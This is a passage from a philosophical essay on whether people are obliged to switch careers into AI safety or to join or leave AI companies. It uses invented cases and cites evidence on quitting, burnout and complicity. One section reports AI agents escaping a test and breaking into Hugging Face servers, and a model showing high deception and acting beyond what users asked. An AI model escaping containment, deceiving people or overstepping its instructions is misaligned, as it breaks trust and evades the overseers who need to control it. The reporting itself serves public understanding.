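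Family and friends can share the burden of a career change. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a forum post from August 2026, describes people who came to hate the city they had moved to, or whose partners could not make the move work. Its author spent the summer at Constellation, an office shared by staff from many AI safety organisations, where people often live, eat and spend weekends with others in the field. One resident arrived ready to make a major life change, burned out quickly and returned towards a more conventional path. Mid-career people usually have more to give up, such as a professional reputation and their children's schools. A parent may agree that AI is dangerous and still think a child is crazy to drop out of university over it. These are one person's impressions of an intense programme, and the author planned to check them by interviewing workers and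 their families.

A person who switches also stops using skills that took years to learn. Michelle Hutchinson, a careers adviser with a doctorate in philosophy, said on a 2022 podcast from 80,000 Hours that she had prepared for an academic career and now hardly uses her training. She didn't regret switching, and thought it often works out well, particularly for people who do it fairly early. However, someone who bitterly regretted leaving academia would be less likely to advise others on career changes. Mara, after 20 years in music, is also not early in her career.

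### What a coin toss can show about quitting

Comparing people who quit their jobs with people who stayed can't show whether quitting made anyone happier, because the two groups probably differed beforehand. For *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt avoided this problem by setting up a website in 2013 where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were. He collected 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them about quitting a job, and surveyed participants two and six months later.

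People were free to ignore the coin toss, but some followed it. After six months, those who got heads on the job question were 7 percentage points more likely to have quit than those who got tails, and were about 0.36 points happier on a ten-point scale. If the extra quitting explains the whole difference in happiness, people who quit because of the coin toss became about 5 points happier on average (0.36 ÷ 0.07).

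A gain of that size is hard to believe, and the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 9.7 points. The coin changed so few people's behaviour that a small chance difference in happiness could produce a large estimated effect. At two months, Levitt found no clear effect of quitting on happiness. When he combined all the important decisions, including breaking up and moving house, he got a somewhat more precise estimate of 2.2 points at six months.

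Mara would start with a year of training, so the question about going back to school may be closer to her choice. Levitt's estimate for that question was almost exactly zero at six months, with a margin of about 2.5 points either way. Many of those people would still have been studying, so the result can't show whether the training was worthwhile.

Levitt's participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of his work. They were also undecided, and 80,000 Hours' *Randomised experiment* rightly limits its advice to people who are "genuinely unsure" whether to quit. If Tomas has been undecided for months about the safety team's offer, the study gives him some reason to suspect that he is being too cautious. It is much less relevant to Mara, who has no doubt that she would miss music. Levitt didn't separate people who left a dull job from people who gave up a vocation,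 and he measured how they felt only six months later.

### Choosing a career out of duty

People might also fare worse if they choose a career because they think they must. For *Moral Reasoning Strategies and Wise Career Decision Making at School and University*, McLoughlin, Pendrous and colleagues (2023) asked 491 British adults why they had made their career choices when they left school or university. The sample resembled the population in age, sex and ethnicity. One researcher marked each answer for reasoning about character and a flourishing life, about consequences, and about rules or duties. The team then compared the answers with how well people said their lives were going.

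People who had reasoned about character tended to be slightly better off. Their reasoning had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.10 for reasoning about consequences. Reasoning about duty had weak negative correlations with several measures, including −0.13 with positive feelings and −0.11 with financial security. The stronger of these two accounts for less than 2% of the variation in positive feelings between people.

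This is poor evidence against a duty to do AI risk work. The researchers counted meeting family expectations as duty, along with going to university because most people at school did. They counted wanting to serve the common good as character, so someone who switched to AI safety out of compassion could have been placed in that category. Participants were also recalling decisions from years or decades earlier, and someone who is unhappy now may be more likely to remember having had no choice. Growing up poor could both narrow a person's options and make her later life harder, which would produce a correlation even if her style of reasoning had no effect.

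### Burnout, guilt and who answers surveys

Studies of people who already work on problems like AI risk are more relevant but weaker. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026, Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, described his team's survey of people working on AI, other threats to human survival, animal welfare and similar causes. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Of those who answered, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% reported some burnout and 56% reported guilt. Such difficulties had led 45% to consider cutting back or leaving, although few appeared to have clinical anxiety or depression.

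The burnout figure could easily be off by 11 points in either direction, even if the 80 respondents had been chosen at random. They volunteered, and people under strain may be more willing to fill in a survey about strain. But the survey probably missed many who had already burned out and left. It also had no comparison group, and some of the strain may come from ambitious office work in general, since Lenny's Newsletter (2026) found that burnout among tech workers had risen by 11 points in a year.

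Surveys of effective altruists as a whole are more encouraging. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* reports that most respondents to the movement's main survey in 2022 said their involvement had a neutral or good effect on their mental health. The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which wrote the post, warns that the survey probably under-represents people who left after bad experiences. The team also knows of no study that compares effective altruists with similar people outside the movement.

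An earlier survey of 303 people, reported in *EA mental health survey results and analysis*, found that more involved respondents had slightly better mental health, but the link could have been due to chance. In the previous two weeks, respondents had worked 16,737 hours and lost 1,758 to mental illness, though some may have been ill before they joined the movement. *2021 EA mental health survey results* drew on 352 responses to a survey designed to learn about members who struggle, so it can't show how common such struggles are.

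A fellowship could study how switching careers affects people by asking all its applicants about their wellbeing when they apply and every year afterward. It would need to include those it turned down and those who later left the field. It should also ask whether they would make the same choice again, since someone can be tired and still be glad she switched.

Staying in an old job can be painful too. Rodriguez (2026), who interviewed Greenberg for the podcast, reports that some people in his survey felt less anxious once they started concrete work. If fear about AI already keeps Mara awake, any relief she would get from helping should be subtracted from what she would lose by switching.

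### A switch for five years

The estimate that Mara loses five good years assumes that she never returns to music. 80,000 Hours suggested in April 2025 that people could go back. It argued that the chance of someone building powerful AI is unusually high until about 2030 and lower afterwards, which makes the years until then especially important. If AI transforms the world by then, it said, those who switched will have taken part in one of the most important transitions in history. If it doesn't, they will have time to return to their previous path, knowing more about a technology that still matters.

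This is plausible for Tomas, who would return to ordinary engineering with useful experience. Teachers and accountants could probably find work again too. It is much less true of a dancer, or of a young academic competing for a permanent post, because their best opportunities come at a particular age. Mara is in between, because she could find new pupils, but performers might stop commissioning her if they heard nothing from her for years.

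A temporary switch is harder to justify refusing than a permanent one, because being able to return would greatly reduce what she gives up. Suppose each year away from music is as bad for her as losing two good months of life, so that 30 years away would be as bad as losing five good years. Four years away would then equal a loss of eight months, and rebuilding her career might add another four, for a total of one year. If she could do most of her good in those four years, she would still save nearly 80 lives in expectation for a fifth of the sacrifice, and she would need a prerogative of about 3,200 to decline.

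Forecasters disagree about how long such a switch would have to last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). He also released a debate between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). According to his summary, Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

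If Mara started training in January 2027, she could start work in 2028. If Kokotajlo is right, superintelligence would arrive while she was still a student. If Patel is right, she would have at most two or three years of useful work and could return to music before she was 40. If Erdil's median is right and human analysts remain useful until then, she could be needed until she was about 48, and policy would in effect have become her career.

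A short forecast reduces Mara's sacrifice, but it strengthens the case for asking Tomas to move more than it strengthens the case for asking her, because he needs no training. A long forecast gives her time to use her training but makes a return to music less realistic. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needs a plan either way. A one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years is enough to make the work urgent for people who can already do it.

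Some old careers may also disappear. If AI soon does all the accounting, an accountant who joined a policy institute will have no profession to return to, but she would have lost it even if she had stayed, so she gives up less by switching. Mara's pupils might still want a human teacher, so she could have more to return to.

A temporary demand can also be extended repeatedly. Someone who switched in 2025 might find in 2030 that the danger was still ahead, and hear that the next five years were crucial. Before switching, people could set a date to reconsider and decide what evidence would justify staying longer.

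### Obligation or opportunity

Singer used the language of obligation. In 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a different attitude, "excited altruism", in which people look for the most effective ways to help because they find doing so exciting. An obliged altruist and an excited one might both take Mara's fellowship, but only the obliged one would think she had done wrong if she turned it down.

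80,000 Hours makes no strong claims about obligation, and the way it advises people is closer to Karnofsky's. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2022, Hutchinson said that younger people often want an adviser to tell them which option is best, and that she and her colleagues can't do that. Her colleague Habiba Islam asks permission before turning a conversation about someone's next job into one about the world's biggest problems. Greenberg recommends that people work out everything they value for its own sake and balance those values, so that no single moral aim takes over.

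This restraint fits how little advisers can know. Whether Mara must switch depends on what she would lose, whether anyone would hire her and who would take her place. An adviser who has spoken to her for an hour can't know much about any of these. If he can't even say which career would be best for her, he has little basis for saying it would be wrong to refuse one.

But avoiding the word "duty" may do little to prevent guilt. Rodriguez told Greenberg that she lives as though it were true that people who aren't doing more should feel guilty. She works for 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known careers adviser, which doesn't tell people they are obliged to do this work. More than half the people in his survey also reported guilt. Some may have absorbed Singer's view, or may be comparing themselves with colleagues who work longer hours. But people who believe that billions could die, and that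 they might help prevent it, can feel guilty without being told they should.

### Whether a demanding norm defeats itself

Greenberg argues that people who drive themselves with fear and guilt often undermine their own goals. Fear prepares the body for short bursts of action. Even an athlete who cares only about winning needs days off. He calls harsh self-criticism "dirty fuel", a term he borrows from Stephen Zerfas. He accepts that it often works, but thinks it can lead to burnout. He suggests trying other sources of motivation, such as excitement about a project or working with a friend, on small tasks first.

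Whether overwork is self-defeating depends partly on how long the work will matter. At 50 weeks a year, someone who works 60 hours a week for three years and then burns out works 9,000 hours in total, while someone who works 40 hours a week for ten years works 20,000. But if only the first three years matter, the person who burns out contributes 9,000 hours and the other contributes 6,000. The case for rest is therefore weaker when time is short, as *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* argues.

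Greenberg's argument could still hold over three years if exhausted people do much worse work. In his survey, 52% of respondents said that psychological difficulties hurt their effectiveness or productivity at least moderately. This gives his argument some support, but respondents were judging themselves, and his team did not measure their output.

It is also unclear how much of the burnout comes from feeling obliged. A senior programme manager quoted in *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* suggested that high moral stakes make it hard to stop thinking about work, even for people who don't work especially long hours. The post also describes unclear instructions, unreliable managers and socialising mostly with colleagues. Employers could improve their management even if everyone's views about what morality requires stayed the same.

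A demanding message might also put recruits off. Suppose 1,000 people hear that AI risk work is a great opportunity, and 20 of them switch careers. Another 1,000 hear that they must switch, and 30 do, but 200 others are so annoyed that they stop listening. The second group has more recruits at first, but it will end up with fewer if more than ten of them soon quit and all 20 in the first group stay. The demanding message may also have lost some of the 200 as future donors or voters. These numbers are guesses, and different ones could change which message works better. Surveys of people who have already joined can't show which guesses are right. 80,000 Hours could find out more by sending different versions of an article to randomly chosen subscribers, then recording who applied for jobs and who was still in the field two years later.

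The long-run effect of calling a career change a duty could differ from the immediate one. Singer discussed a similar worry in 1972, that people would stop following a moral code that was too strict. He replied that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what others do and expect. In a society where a rich man who gives 5% of his income is considered very generous, a proposal to give half will sound absurd. If many people changed careers to reduce serious dangers, asking someone to do so might seem much less extreme.

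### What to say and what is right

Suppose an experiment showed that fewer people switch careers when advisers tell them they have a duty to. Advisers who want more people to switch would then have a good reason to stop saying it, but this would not show that Mara may keep composing. If a doctor's lectures make his patients smoke more, he should stop lecturing them, but smoking is still bad for them. Telling someone about a duty has its own consequences, so a consequentialist can think that Mara has a duty to switch and that it would be wrong to tell her. Railton's distinction between what makes an act right and how people should decide also allows this.

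Singer used the same distinction when he wrote for the public. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), he suggested that financially comfortable people give about 5% of their income, and that the very rich give more. He still thought morality requires more than this, but he feared that demanding it would discourage people from giving at all.

A milder message can be misleading, however. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* objects to self-care as a recruitment strategy because it feels dishonest and encourages people to care about looking well rested instead of having a life. An adviser who thought Mara was obliged to switch but spoke only of exciting opportunities would also be hiding something she might want to know. He could still recommend a modest first step, as long as he answered honestly if she asked what he believed. An adviser who is unsure whether she has a duty can honestly say so.

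Burnout can affect what is right more directly when the work itself is likely to cause it. If switching would exhaust Mara within two years, it would do less good and harm her more, whether or not anyone called it a duty. Both effects would count under Singer's strong principle, which might then permit her to decline.

For rule consequentialists such as Brad Hooker, the effects of a demanding norm matter even more. They hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best consequences if nearly everyone accepted them, and those consequences include the difficulty of getting people to accept the rules. If teaching people a duty to change careers caused widespread misery and produced few useful workers, the best rules would not include it, and Mara would do nothing wrong by staying in music. But a survey of around 80 volunteers is very little evidence about what would happen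 if whole generations grew up with such a rule.

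## Joining, refusing or leaving an AI company

Many AI risk jobs are at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the systems that safety researchers fear. Suppose the safety team that wants to hire Tomas is at one of these companies, and he thinks it is endangering the world. He might make the company safer by joining, but he would also be working for it. His duty to help others may conflict with his duty not to take part in harming them, and most people think the duty not to harm is stricter. Even if Mara may keep composing when strangers need her help, for example, she may not kill a stranger to do so.

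### George and the weapons laboratory

George, the chemist whom Williams discussed alongside Jim, faces a similar choice. He has poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with greater zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, because his family would have an income and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams thought George could rightly refuse, since each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, rather than what other people do.

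Like George, Tomas objects to his prospective employer and hopes to make it less dangerous. But George would help by doing his job badly. He would slow the research only because he was less keen than his rival, and he would have to hide this from the laboratory. Tomas's company wants him to find out whether its models deceive people, so he would help by doing the job well. He has no objection to that work, only to other things the company does.

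In other ways, Tomas has less reason to accept than George. If Tomas declines, the job will probably go to another safety researcher who shares his fears, not to a zealot. He also loses less by refusing, because he already has a job and other employers want engineers.

George has more in common with Nadia, another invented engineer. The same company wants to hire her to make its models more capable. She is worried about AI, and whoever took the job in her place might not be. She could tell herself that it is better for a careful person to do the work.

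### If someone else would do it anyway

MacAskill developed this kind of reasoning to defend what he calls morally controversial careers, which people typically have a strong reason to avoid apart from the overall consequences. His examples include working for an oil company and speculating on wheat. He argued that it is often ethically better to take such a job and give away much of the pay than to give less from an innocent job. He didn't extend this to careers he considered reprehensible, such as contract killing.

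In one of his cases, Sophie could earn more as a petrochemical engineer than in any other job. If she refuses the job, someone else will do the same work and the company will emit just as much carbon dioxide. Accepting it therefore leaves nobody worse off, and it benefits the people who receive her donations. He concluded that the harm the company does gives her no reason to refuse.

A wheat speculator is harder to defend, because her trades will harm different people than her replacement's would have. MacAskill replied that she doesn't intend the harm. If she does less damage than her replacement would, she resembles someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does at least as much, the good her donations do must far outweigh the harm from her trading. He thought it would be wrong, for example, to kill 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others.

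His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another owner would have. Nearly everyone admires him for it, so working for an evil organisation can't always be wrong.

MacAskill granted that George's integrity might give him a reason to refuse, but thought many people are in a different position. A graduate may have no deep commitment against an industry, or she may be mistaken about what her commitment requires. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thought this showed more integrity than resigning would have.

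None of these examples fits Nadia well. Schindler did his job badly on purpose, and if Nadia did the same, she would deceive her employer and might soon lose her job. Sophie's defence depends on her adding nothing to the harm. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) rejects that assumption for AI companies. A job offer is evidence that Nadia would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit probably lets them do more work.

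An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours made a different argument for taking jobs like Nadia's. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. One more person would increase that number by only about 1/6,000, and what she learned might make her much more useful to AI safety later. 80,000 Hours doesn't dismiss this argument but is wary of it because people could use it to justify unethical actions.

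A small share of an enormous harm can still be a large harm. If the work of 6,000 people created a 5% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, each person would have added, on average, a 1-in-120,000 chance of catastrophe, or about 67,000 expected deaths. Even if Nadia added only a hundredth of that, she would cause about 667 expected deaths. She would need strong evidence that her later safety work would more than make up for them.

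### Complicity

Being replaceable also doesn't excuse someone from complicity, which means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong by knowingly contributing to it. A getaway driver is complicit in a robbery even if three other drivers were waiting for the job. Cholbi gives people great freedom in choosing careers, but thinks a particular job can be wrong even when the career is innocent, such as working as an accountant for the Mafia. 80,000 Hours likewise sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would otherwise do it.

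It is less clear whether safety work makes someone complicit. Suppose a bus company with reckless drivers hires a mechanic to maintain the brakes. She makes every journey safer, but if passengers would not board without her assurance that the brakes work, she also helps to keep the buses on the road. A safety team can similarly help an AI company by reassuring customers, regulators and recruits.

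Some safety research also makes AI products better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains models on people's judgements of their answers. 80,000 Hours thinks this method has helped people control models but has arguably sped up the field, leaving less time to deal with other risks.

If Tomas's work did only good, his job would save 267 lives in expectation. Suppose that at an AI company his work would also speed up the development of dangerous systems, causing 160 deaths in expectation. He would still save 107 lives on balance. But if a death he helps to cause counts for twice as much as a death he prevents, the harm counts as 320 deaths, which outweighs the 267 lives saved, and he should refuse the job. Both the 160 and the doubling are invented, and nobody knows the true values. Tomas can at least ask what the team has published, whether its findings have ever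 delayed a product, and whether he could do similar research elsewhere.

### The argument over AI company jobs

80,000 Hours substantially revised its advice on working at AI companies in August 2024, and its answer is "it's complicated". It thinks some people could do more good at an AI company than anywhere else, and favours roles in safety research, governance, information security and designing policies for releasing models safely. People in these roles may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than they would elsewhere. It recommends avoiding most other roles, including sales, fundraising, design and research on more powerful models, unless the applicant feels "awesome" about the company as a force for good.

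80,000 Hours thinks a responsible company could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe, partly by setting an example. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy" for managing the risks of its models, which seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies within a year. A responsible company that stays ahead might also discourage careless ones from entering the field. That argument is convenient for any company that wants to move fast, and 80,000 Hours warns applicants that employees who make such claims are mostly sincere but work there because they believe in the company's decisions. It also discloses that Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

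Some critics think nobody should take these jobs. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no leading company has a workable plan for making smarter-than-human AI safe, and that one more researcher is unlikely to change this. Confidentiality agreements might also keep any important discovery inside the company. Tomas might make little difference wherever he works, but the risk of secrecy gives him a reason to prefer a university or a nonprofit.

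In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) objected to judging individuals who do safety work at AI companies, because outsiders seldom know why someone took a job and nobody knows which strategy will succeed. Most commenters disagreed. Habryka argued that a company can label a job "AI safety" when its main effect is to bring in more money, and so recruit people who would refuse to work on capabilities. Another commenter, levin, said that people acting in good faith need to hear that others think their work is harmful. Larks also disliked the rule against criticism but thought it was often good for people worried about AI to join these companies, because safety depends on persuading the people who build the systems.

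Given Habryka's point, a job title is weak evidence of what the job involves. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other roles instead. If that happened to Tomas, he would be considering Nadia's job, and his reasons for joining a safety team would no longer apply.

### How a job can change someone's judgement

Tomas might join with sound views and gradually lose them. Some people warned 80,000 Hours that employees change their minds under the influence of the people around them, for reasons the employees wouldn't endorse. MacAskill called a similar danger "corruption", and suggested that people who plan to donate their pay should announce it publicly or bind themselves with a legal deed. A deed can't keep Tomas's beliefs accurate, but before he starts he could write down what would make him leave and give a copy to a friend who works elsewhere.

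Money makes the problem worse, because AI companies often pay partly in shares and reward people for staying, an arrangement known as "golden handcuffs". If Tomas would lose $1 million in shares by resigning this year, he has a strong financial motive to judge the company's latest decision acceptable. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry.

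Believing that AI is dangerous may not protect someone from this. In the comments on Eevee's post, Søren Elverlin recalled meeting an Anthropic developer at a party who put the chance of catastrophe at 50%. The developer worked on capabilities and did not seem to have thought much about safety. This is one man's memory of a conversation, and it can't show that the job had changed the developer's mind, but it suggests that a person can think catastrophe is quite likely without it much affecting their work.

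80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company, keep some savings and be ready to quit. Someone who could not afford to leave, or who is easily swayed by colleagues, has a good reason not to join.

### Have insiders changed what companies do?

Events at OpenAI in 2026 provide evidence both for and against working at an AI company. In July the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not notice for a week, according to Fortune (2026). It paused the training of new models for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments more securely. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said, days before OpenAI announced the pause in August, that it trusted its safeguards and saw no need to slow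 down.

In September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had also gone beyond what users asked without checking with them. Researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

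This is good evidence that safety staff can affect a company's decisions, since somebody had to run the tests and somebody senior had to act on the results. It is weaker evidence about what Tomas would add, because another tester might well have found the same faults. OpenAI also had other reasons to be cautious. The Hugging Face attack had embarrassed it, and Axios noted that it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

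On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

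The researchers disputed this. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials. They also feared that what the company had said about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

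The public evidence doesn't show whether the researchers' account or OpenAI's is right. If the researchers are right, an insider who presses for safety can lose the position that made him useful. The case is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats dissent if the company's account is correct. Either way, a safety researcher's influence depends on keeping the trust of managers whose decisions he may need to oppose.

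The earlier evidence is just as mixed. In spring 2024 several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team resigned, reportedly because the company had not given them the computing power it had publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Yet in autumn 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, employees threatened to leave and he was soon back in charge. Staff who act together have great power over such a company, though in that case they used it to restore its leader.

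80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people working at AI companies that they have rare influence, which may soon disappear. It mentions employees whose concerns about OpenAI's political activities led the company to make clarifications and commitments. It also lists people who left and had influence elsewhere, such as Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo, who founded a forecasting group. These successes were chosen to encourage readers, so they can't show how often people who stay or leave succeed. Even a successful departure can have mixed effects. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021, partly over safety, and started Anthropic, which produced an influential safety policy but also became another competitor in the AI race.

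### When refusing, joining or resigning could be a duty

If Nadia expects her work to cause 667 deaths, she has a duty to refuse the job. She would probably give up some pay and prestige but could keep her profession, and a higher salary can't justify that many deaths. George would sacrifice more by refusing, since his family needs the money, but most people would still say that poverty can't excuse knowingly helping to kill hundreds of people.

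This conclusion creates a problem for the defence that Mara need not act because 13 seconds of expected life per person is too little to require it. Nadia's 667 deaths are spread over 8 billion people, each of whom loses less than two minutes of expected life, so the same reasoning might excuse Nadia too. But we would not excuse a factory owner whose pollution killed 667 unidentified people on the ground that each person's risk was tiny. Mara's defenders must therefore say that small risks count for more when we impose them than when we fail to remove them, or excuse Mara for some other reason, such as the size of her sacrifice.

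Scheffler's prerogative alone can't explain Nadia's duty to refuse. Kagan pointed out in 1984 that it would also allow a person to harm others for her own projects. Anyone who thinks that Mara may stay in music but Nadia must refuse needs a separate rule against doing harm.

Nadia might sincerely believe that her company is the careful one and that helping it lead would make everyone safer. If so, she wouldn't be knowingly doing harm, but she should be suspicious of that belief because acting on it would earn her so much money.

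A duty to join is harder to establish. Tomas probably had to accept the safety team's offer when the work and pay were nearly the same as at the retailer. But if he thinks the team's employer is endangering the world, that difference between the jobs gives him a serious reason to refuse. He can also look for similar work at a government institute, a university or a nonprofit such as METR. A duty to join is most plausible when no outside job would do, for instance if Tomas were the only available person who could prevent the theft of a dangerous model. Even Williams thought Jim should probably shoot one prisoner to save nineteen, and securing a model is far less terrible.

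After joining, Tomas may have a duty to resign if his managers move him to harmful work and he can't change their minds. He could lose his shares, his colleagues and perhaps his chance of another job in the industry. These losses are a reason to prepare for resignation, but they don't justify continuing to do serious harm. If his own work is still useful and he merely disagrees with the company, he may do more good by staying. He might even have a duty to stay for a while if he were the only person on the team willing to report a bad test result.

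### Leaving for poetry

Now suppose that Tomas's work is useful and harmless, but after five years on the safety team he wants to leave and write poetry. His choice is the reverse of Mara's, since he would be giving up AI risk work for art.

Under Singer's strong principle, their cases are alike, because who already has the job makes no difference. By that standard, Tomas may have a stronger duty to stay than he had to take the job, because experience has made him harder to replace. If half of his work would go undone without him now, compared with a fifth when he was offered the job, leaving would do two and a half times as much damage as turning it down would have.

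It would be strange, though, to excuse Mara, who has never done any AI risk work, and condemn Tomas after he has done five years of it. Five years is about 10,000 hours, more than 60 times the equal share of 160 hours. Murphy counts sacrifice rather than hours, so Tomas may not have done his share if he enjoyed the work. But if people who took a useful job were never allowed to leave it, many would be wise not to take one. Pummer's view also supports Tomas, since writing poetry is very unlike testing models. Williams's view supports him less if poetry is only a recent interest, because he may not yet have a ground project to protect.

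If Tomas leaves with $1 million in shares, he could also give the money away. It would fund another worker for five years at $200,000 a year, if the team or a similar organisation could find someone suitable. He would still have duties to the people who rely on him. A surgeon may give up surgery, but not in the middle of an operation. If a decision to release a model depends on a test that only Tomas can run, he should finish the test and teach someone else to run the next one before he leaves.
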